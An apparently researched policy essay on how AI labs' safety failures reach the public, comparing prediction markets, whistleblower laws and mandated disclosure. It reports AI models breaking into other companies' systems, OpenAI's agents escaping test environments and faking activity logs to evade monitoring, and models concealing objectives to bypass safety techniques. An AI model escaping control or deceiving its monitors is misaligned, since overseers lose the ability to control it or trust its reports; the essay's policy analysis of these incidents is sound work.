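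If OpenAI itself bet on a launch date, it would not be misappropriating anything, because the launch plan belongs to the company. But it could also change the date whenever it liked, and any change after the bet would look like manipulation.

Macey and Enriques would treat the analyst and the engineer the same way, but they would first ask whether the exchange should offer the contract. One argument against offering it is that a few executives decide when a model comes out. But a few executives also decide on a merger, and Macey and Enriques seem content to let the ordinary fraud rules deal with merger contracts. They would probably accept a contract with a year-end deadline if the exchange barred OpenAI's staff and partners from trading it, limited the size of bets and defined "release" clearly.

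They warn that the danger grows as a contract gets narrower, so a contract on the exact day of the launch would worry them more. Their example is bets on single baseball pitches, which a pitcher can rig without doing anything that looks unusual. A lab could explain moving a launch from Tuesday to Wednesday just as easily. They would almost certainly refuse a contract on whether an executive will say "superintelligence" at the launch event, because they single out bets on what chief executives say on earnings calls.

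They would probably also refuse a contract on whether the new model will break into another company's systems. Such a contract closely resembles the bets they want to exclude on website outages and power cuts, because an employee, or sometimes an outsider, could cause the event. Haugh, Holden and Turk might allow the contract, but not a bet by an employee who knew from confidential test results that a break-in had already happened. Under both proposals, that employee would have to tell someone instead.

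## The case for protected and paid whistleblowing

An employee who reports a hidden break-in can say which model did it, when, and which company's computers it entered, and can attach the logs. Nobody could learn these details from a market price. Whoever receives the report can question the employee, ask the lab for its records and warn the victim before criminals hear about the weakness.

Supporters of protected disclosure argue that an investigator who receives a report in confidence can fix the problem before deciding what the public needs to know. A price move, by contrast, is visible to everyone at once, including people who might exploit the problem. Employees can also hide their identity from their employer by reporting confidentially, or from both the employer and the recipient by reporting anonymously. People find anonymous claims harder to believe, though supporting documents can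 make up for that.

An employee who reports a danger takes most of the risk for a benefit that goes mostly to strangers. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by banning retaliation, or offer a reward that makes it worth taking. California and the European Union have banned retaliation against some people who report dangers at AI companies. Neither pays them, but US financial regulators have paid for reports of fraud for more than a decade.

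### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologized and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released former employees from the promise. But the threat could still have kept people quiet, and OpenAI would have had no reason to carry it out against those who did.

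A few weeks later, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reprinted the letter and discussed it alongside the recent departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI.

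The signatories asked companies to stop using such agreements to silence criticism about risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal acts, were not enough because many of AI's risks were not yet regulated.

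Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements later that year and then introduced a federal bill (Senator Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

### Which reports the law protects

California passed SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019, which the AI Act extends to reports about AI. U.S. Senator Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover the whole United States, but Congress has not passed it.

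| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a work connection to the company, including contractors, shareholders and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What counts | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | A breach of EU law in the areas the directive covers, including the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a serious danger |
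| To whom | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over the employee or the problem | The company or a public authority, and in limited cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company with power over the employee or the problem |
| Remedy for retaliation | Court orders and legal fees, on top of remedies in other California law | Compensation and temporary court orders, under each country's law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

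SB 53 helps employees most once they get to court. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee even without the report. A judge can also order a temporary stop to the retaliation, and must consider whether the retaliation would scare other employees out of speaking up.

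Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the whistleblower on the investigation every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone accused in them. Despite its title, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomes the protection for internal reports and the duty to post a workplace notice of employees' rights.

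The public may learn little of what employees report, because SB 53 exempts their reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may share the reports with other parts of government and, from January 2027, must publish an anonymized summary of them every year.

In Europe, people can report directly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that the tool covers makers of general-purpose models and other AI systems that the office supervises directly. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, adds that it is open to shareholders and members of management as well as employees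 and contractors.

The Commission opened the tool in November 2025, before the law protected its users from retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) said this protection would begin on 2 August 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the Commission acknowledged the gap and emphasized that encryption would hide users' identities in the meantime.

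Under the directive, an employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had other good reasons. The person reporting only needs to have had reasonable grounds to believe that what they said was true. But the directive works through the laws of EU countries, so a researcher in San Francisco probably could not ask a European court to undo a dismissal in California, even though they could write to the AI Office.

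The federal bill would be more useful to American staff, because it covers everyone at a lab and bars companies from making employees sign away their rights. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups asked the committee responsible for the bill to support it. The Senate referred the bill to that committee in May 2025 and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

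### Dangers that break no law

The "Right to Warn" signatories' complaint about unregulated risks still partly applies. SB 53 lets risk staff report a danger even when nobody has broken a law, but only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

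The damage from Claude's January 2026 break-in seems to have been far below $1 billion. An employee who found the break-in before Anthropic did could have argued that a model that gets into one company's computers might do far worse next time, but a court might not have agreed. An engineer outside the safety team would have been in a weaker position. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, but it doesn't generally protect one who reports a danger to the public that breaks no law.

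SB 53 makes it illegal for a large lab to break some of its safety promises, because the lab must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the lab promises in its framework to use a filter against biological weapons but leaves it off for a group of users, an employee can report a breach of the law. But the lab may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who thinks the new version is reckless would then have to show a catastrophic risk.

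A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to Altman, dated 9 September, cites reports that OpenAI's changes made its GPT-6 Astra model less auditable and more prone to deception. This case is more difficult because no US law plainly forbids a company to build a model that is harder to monitor. In Europe, an employee might argue that the changes breach the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models.

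Under the federal bill, an employee would have to show both a serious danger and a failure to respond appropriately to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the second requirement because an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. They support the bill but would also protect people who report breaches of state AI laws. They also identify a gap for outside evaluators, who don't work for the lab but may see it conceal a bad test result.

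Some important facts would probably fall outside all these laws. For example, an employee who published the evidence Anthropic redacted about how much AI was speeding up its research would not be reporting a crime or any specific danger. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is somewhat broader. It protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken a law. It could therefore help staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but it would not obviously cover a report on the pace of research.

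### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers had mishandled sensitive information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a public statement from the company that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking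 out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish the details.

The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, and denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. They said the sudden, poorly explained dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

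Each of them also gave a separate account of the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email. By Wang's account, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies.

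At the end of the month, it was reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

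A lab has a legitimate reason to dislike disappearing messages, because it cannot later check what its staff sent. But using them doesn't show that anyone sent a secret, and many people use them simply for privacy. OpenAI may have stronger evidence but be unable to publish it without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. So far, outsiders have the company's conclusion and the researchers' denial, and no court has tested either. The reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard also differ, so a single explanation may not fit all three dismissals.

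Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, sided with the researchers. On 29 October they asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Their letter, which cites The New York Times, said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. It said the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, employees used the proper internal channel to warn about the kind of failure that followed.

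In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that the public hears about safety incidents only when the labs choose to disclose them. This is slightly overstated, since the UK's AI Security Institute has published its own findings about the labs' models. But employees would have trouble using SB 53 to get around a lab's decision not to disclose. The law protects safety staff who raise a serious enough concern with a manager, but it doesn't protect messages to METR or Redwood, because neither is an authorized recipient. The law also fits Korbak's account badly, because briefing an outside investigator at the company's request is not really whistleblowing.

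Winning a retaliation case has been hard in other industries too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues note that the Department of Labor's narrow readings of the Act led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, often because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries.

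Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to justify the three firings in court if the researchers had made protected reports since early July. Their proposal would also protect unvested equity, which at a lab can be worth more than salary, and stop employers from using an employee's visa as a threat.

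### Paying for reports

The best-known American reward programme is the SEC's, which Congress created in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act. Someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. People can report anonymously through a lawyer, and companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop them from contacting the SEC.

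By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, including $279 million to one person in 2023. The SEC pays them from a fund financed by penalties. A whistleblower's award rises with the penalty, which at least roughly reflects how serious the misconduct was, whereas a bettor's profit depends on how wrong the public is.

There is good evidence that such payments bring out information. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. In health care, employees can often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in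 that industry, compared with 14% in others.

Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so money may not explain the whole gap. Whistleblowers might want to be paid because they risk their jobs. In 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, the person lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly changed responsibilities.

Later researchers looked at whether rewards prevent fraud as well as expose it. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that Dodd-Frank exposed to rewards for the first time with companies that already faced similar state laws before 2010 because state pension funds owned their shares. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the first group relative to the second. This is a better comparison than the one between industries, though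 nobody can count undetected frauds.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) found that regulators started proceedings sooner and won larger penalties when an employee had come forward. This may be partly because employees report the clearest cases.

Money might also put off people who would have reported out of conscience. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel described misconduct to more than 2,000 employees and asked what they would do. For those who already felt a strong duty to report, a reward was sometimes unnecessary or even counterproductive. But *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, found that rewards increased reporting without much reducing other motives. AI safety researchers may resemble the employees who felt a strong duty, since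 some have already given up jobs or equity to speak. Protection and a competent recipient for their reports may matter more to them than a payment.

All these studies concern financial misconduct, where a successful case usually produces a fine. An employee at Anthropic or OpenAI could already seek an SEC award by showing that the company had deceived investors about a safety failure. But the award is a share of the penalty, and there would be no penalty if the company had told investors the truth or the danger broke no law.

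Applying the percentage formula to AI safety laws would not help much either. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even 30% of the maximum would be $300,000, less than many lab researchers earn in a year. A government could instead pay fixed sums for confirmed reports of serious danger. It would also have to decide whether safety staff qualify, since finding dangers is their job. The SEC generally makes compliance officers and internal auditors report inside the company and wait 120 days before they can claim an award.

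### Whether anyone would act

Regulators had heard allegations about the Equity Funding fraud for about two years before it collapsed in 1973. Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted even longer after the SEC was first warned. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, told the agency in 2000 that Madoff's returns were too good to be true, and sent further warnings over the following years. SEC staff examined Madoff's business but missed the fraud, which came out only when it collapsed in December 2008. The agency's inspector general later found that inexperienced staff had failed to follow up obvious leads. Partly in response, Congress soon created the SEC's reward programme and a dedicated whistleblower office.

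AI regulators could repeat these mistakes, and a delay of a few months is long when labs release new models several times a year. The EU directive normally gives an authority three months to respond, or six in justified cases, and a whistleblower who sees no appropriate action by then may go public. Someone who reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger may go public at once. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects such disclosures. Gitau and colleagues recommend that the federal bill protect them when reporting has failed, would be futile or would take too long.

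The California Attorney General's office has shown that it will sue a lab, at least once an incident is public. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The office did not need a whistleblower to learn of the attack, but one could help it prove what managers knew and when.

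False reports are a smaller problem than they may seem. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, but more than 14,000 came from two people, and it made awards to 47 people. The SEC pays only after a successful case, so a false report earns nothing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous cases. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) reports that larger rewards under the False Claims Act brought more lawsuits and that the government joined a larger share of them. An investigation can still hurt an innocent company, and sorting through thousands of weak tips takes staff time.

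The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. A lawyer who receives a log of a model's behavior may not be able to tell a dangerous failure from a routine bug, and the people who can tell the difference often work at the labs. An agency can hire specialists or ask an outside evaluator for help. Lawmakers could also let employees take a concern to an approved technical organization first, much as the "Right to Warn" signatories proposed. That organization could judge the evidence and pass serious cases on to a regulator with the power to demand the rest of the evidence. But employees would be sharing a lab's secrets with one more organization, which would need good enough security to protect those secrets.

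## The case for making companies disclose

The public won't learn about a failed test at a lab if everyone who knows about it is afraid to report it and thinks it dishonest to bet on it. Supporters of mandated disclosure say that access to public safety information should not depend on one person's courage or greed. They would require the company to report, since it holds the logs and test results and can disclose them without anyone risking a career.

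Companies in some other industries already have to disclose problems. American drug makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, even if they doubt that the drug caused them.

### Why good news comes out by itself

Some economists would question the need for a disclosure law. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) showed that sellers will sometimes reveal everything voluntarily, because buyers draw conclusions from a seller's silence.

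Suppose many labs run the same safety test, scored from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. Customers pay more for a safer model. A lab may keep its score secret but can't lie about it. If all the labs stay silent, customers assume an average score of 50, so every lab that scored above 50 publishes. Customers then know that the silent labs scored below 50, and assume an average of 25. Now the labs that scored between 25 and 50 want to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

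Voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before the law required nutrition labels, low-fat dressings carried them, but most of the fattier ones did not. After the law changed, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so some shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

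Ronald Dye found a reason why even clever buyers might not assume the worst. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), buyers don't know whether the seller has anything to disclose. Say a lab has a test result with probability *p*, and otherwise has none and can't prove it. Some silent labs are then innocent, which gives the others somewhere to hide. A lab publishes only if its score beats what customers assume about silent labs. The cutoff *t* is the score at which the two are equal:

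*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

The numerator adds up the expected scores of the labs with no result (average 50) and the labs hiding a bad one (average *t*/2). The denominator is the share of labs that stay silent. The solution is *t* = 100√(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a lab has a result | Labs hide scores below | Share of silent labs that are hiding one |
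|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 96% | 17 | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

Even when outsiders are 96% sure that a lab has a result, the worst scores stay secret.

Benchmark scores fit Grossman and Milgrom's account fairly well. Outsiders know that a lab tests a new model on the standard benchmarks before selling it, so a missing score looks suspicious. Incidents are closer to Dye's case, because outsiders don't know whether a model broke out of a test last month. A lab that reports nothing may have had no incident or, like Anthropic after the January 2026 break-in, may not know that it had one.

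Unravelling also relies on customers paying less to companies that stay silent. A customer who wants good code may not care much whether the model that writes it once broke into a stranger's computers, and the stranger, who cares a great deal, can't put this pressure on the company because they aren't a customer.

A law could deal with both problems by requiring every lab to sign a declaration each quarter that either lists its incidents or states that it knows of none. A lab that wanted to hide an incident would then have to lie, and a regulator could punish it for lying. The main laws on frontier AI don't seem to go that far.

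### The duties in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their makers a year later.

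| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a lab must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code |
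| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for imminent danger | New York's Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | The lab's safety framework, a report with each new model and, from 2027, a yearly anonymized summary of incidents | The lab's safety framework, a report with each new model and a yearly report from the department | Summaries of the lab's safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
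| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York entries rely on Davis Polk, a law firm, for the recipient and the reports on new models. The penalties come from eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which was written before the March amendments. The 24-hour rule comes from an online encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

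SB 53's details matter most because New York copied its definition of an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A lab must report unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Even if no harm results, it must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

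A lab therefore wouldn't have to report the theft of an entire frontier model if nobody was hurt. The January break-in probably falls outside the definition too, since nobody was injured and the model had been told in its test instructions that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon filters didn't meet the definition either. It may have breached the company's safety framework, but SB 53 doesn't require labs to report such breaches.

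SB 53 requires more disclosure about capabilities. When a large lab offers a new frontier model to outsiders, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It doesn't have to publish a report on a model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The lab sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

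The European trigger is broader in some ways. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines are counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, which is voluntary. Meta refused, so it has to show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

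OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face appears to fall under the five-day rule, but the Act exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered its experimental models, and the Commission could reply that a test takes place in real-world conditions once it reaches the open internet.

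For a lab with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California can charge at most $1 million per violation. A lab that expected to lose $100 million in business from a safety scandal would save money by not disclosing the problem and paying California's fine.

### Attempts to replace the state laws

Congress could override the state laws, including SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would block state laws aimed at AI model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington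 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. But that draft would also override state AI laws.

Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. California and New York both let a lab meet its incident-reporting duty by following federal rules instead, if the state has approved those rules.

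### What a listed lab tells its investors

Anthropic took on a different set of disclosure duties when it sold shares to the public. Its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills 2026) puts that section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

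Parts of Anthropic's S-1 filing are frank about risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

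These warnings describe what could happen. An investor who read all 69,800 words would learn that a model might escape its controls, but not necessarily whether one already had. American securities law puts some limit on such omissions. In March 2018 Google discovered a bug that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the bug and kept telling investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A lab that warns of possible break-ins while hiding a serious one would run a similar risk.

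The hidden fact still has to be material. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. Suppose a flaw in a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage to other people, and the lab would pay for a tenth of the damage. The expected loss to the public is $500 million. The expected loss to shareholders is $50 million, or 0.005% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. The lab's lawyers could reasonably advise that the flaw isn't material.

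The difference grows with the size of the disaster, since shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Other people would bear any losses beyond what the company and its insurers could pay.

Whether an incident matters to investors also depends on the company's size. An incident that would alarm Anthropic's investors might be too small to matter to Alphabet's, even though Google DeepMind's model would be just as dangerous. Many things that investors badly want to know, such as the loss of a large customer, threaten nobody's safety. SB 53 also separates safety from investors' losses by stating that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage to property.

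Listed companies must report some events quickly. For example, a company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. But that rule was written for incidents that affect the company's own systems and data, not for cases where its product breaks into someone else's.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) calls for Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering the risks to everyone else. In it, Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and it could include this information there. Chakravorti writes that its disclosures on this have so far described effort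 more than results.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

Outsiders can't tell how well labs are complying with SB 53, because the law exempts incident reports from California's public records act. The first anonymized summary of these reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that state lawmakers also called it "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law.

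The attack on Hugging Face that summer showed how little the law might require. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers it "far from clear" that the attack triggered any duty to report. Nobody was injured, and the damage seems to have been well below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for such a duty. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so a prosecutor could argue that they deceived the company to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the deception didn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

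State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the attack "would have been covered by SB 1047 had it been signed into law." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that earlier bill in 2024. It would have required labs to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. A lab would have had 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred.

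No disclosure deadline would have helped until OpenAI knew about the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED.

California's investigators then had trouble getting the details. They subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Attorney General's office sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accused the company of stonewalling (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI had by then admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

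These are one side's allegations, and some of the 80 cases may have been trivial. But the public learned the number from a lawsuit, after investigators had asked for it, which suggests that people were learning little through the ordinary reporting duties. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision but not SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can be based on breaches of other laws.

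The attack changed OpenAI's public position on SB 53, a California law it had opposed. In August the company asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*), but they do not appear to have amended the law since.

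### How a lab could avoid telling

A lab decides for itself whether an incident meets the legal definition. New York's wording may make this worse. Under the agreement that Hochul described when first signing the RAISE Act, the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident occurred (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memo). A lab whose lawyers take two months to reach that determination could still report on time. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, which is stricter in principle, although a lab can still argue about what it had discovered.

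Lawmakers could fix much of this by counting the reporting deadline from when a lab reasonably suspects an incident, as the European code does, and by requiring labs to report near misses. Labs would then send in many reports of minor faults, and someone would have to read them. That extra work seems tolerable while only a handful of companies train frontier models.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. SB 53 lets labs redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A lab must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. This lets investigators check later whether the lab redacted honestly, but readers of the public version can't. An outside reviewer who reads both versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report,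 can partly solve this problem.

A duty to disclose might also lead labs to test less. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, shows how this can happen with sellers. If sellers may keep their test results secret, buyers suspect that a silent seller has failed a test, so sellers test and publish. If sellers must publish every result, a seller that hasn't tested can truthfully say that it has no results, and buyers have less reason to think badly of it. A compulsory disclosure law can therefore produce less information than no law. Managers might also discourage staff from putting worries in writing. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation."

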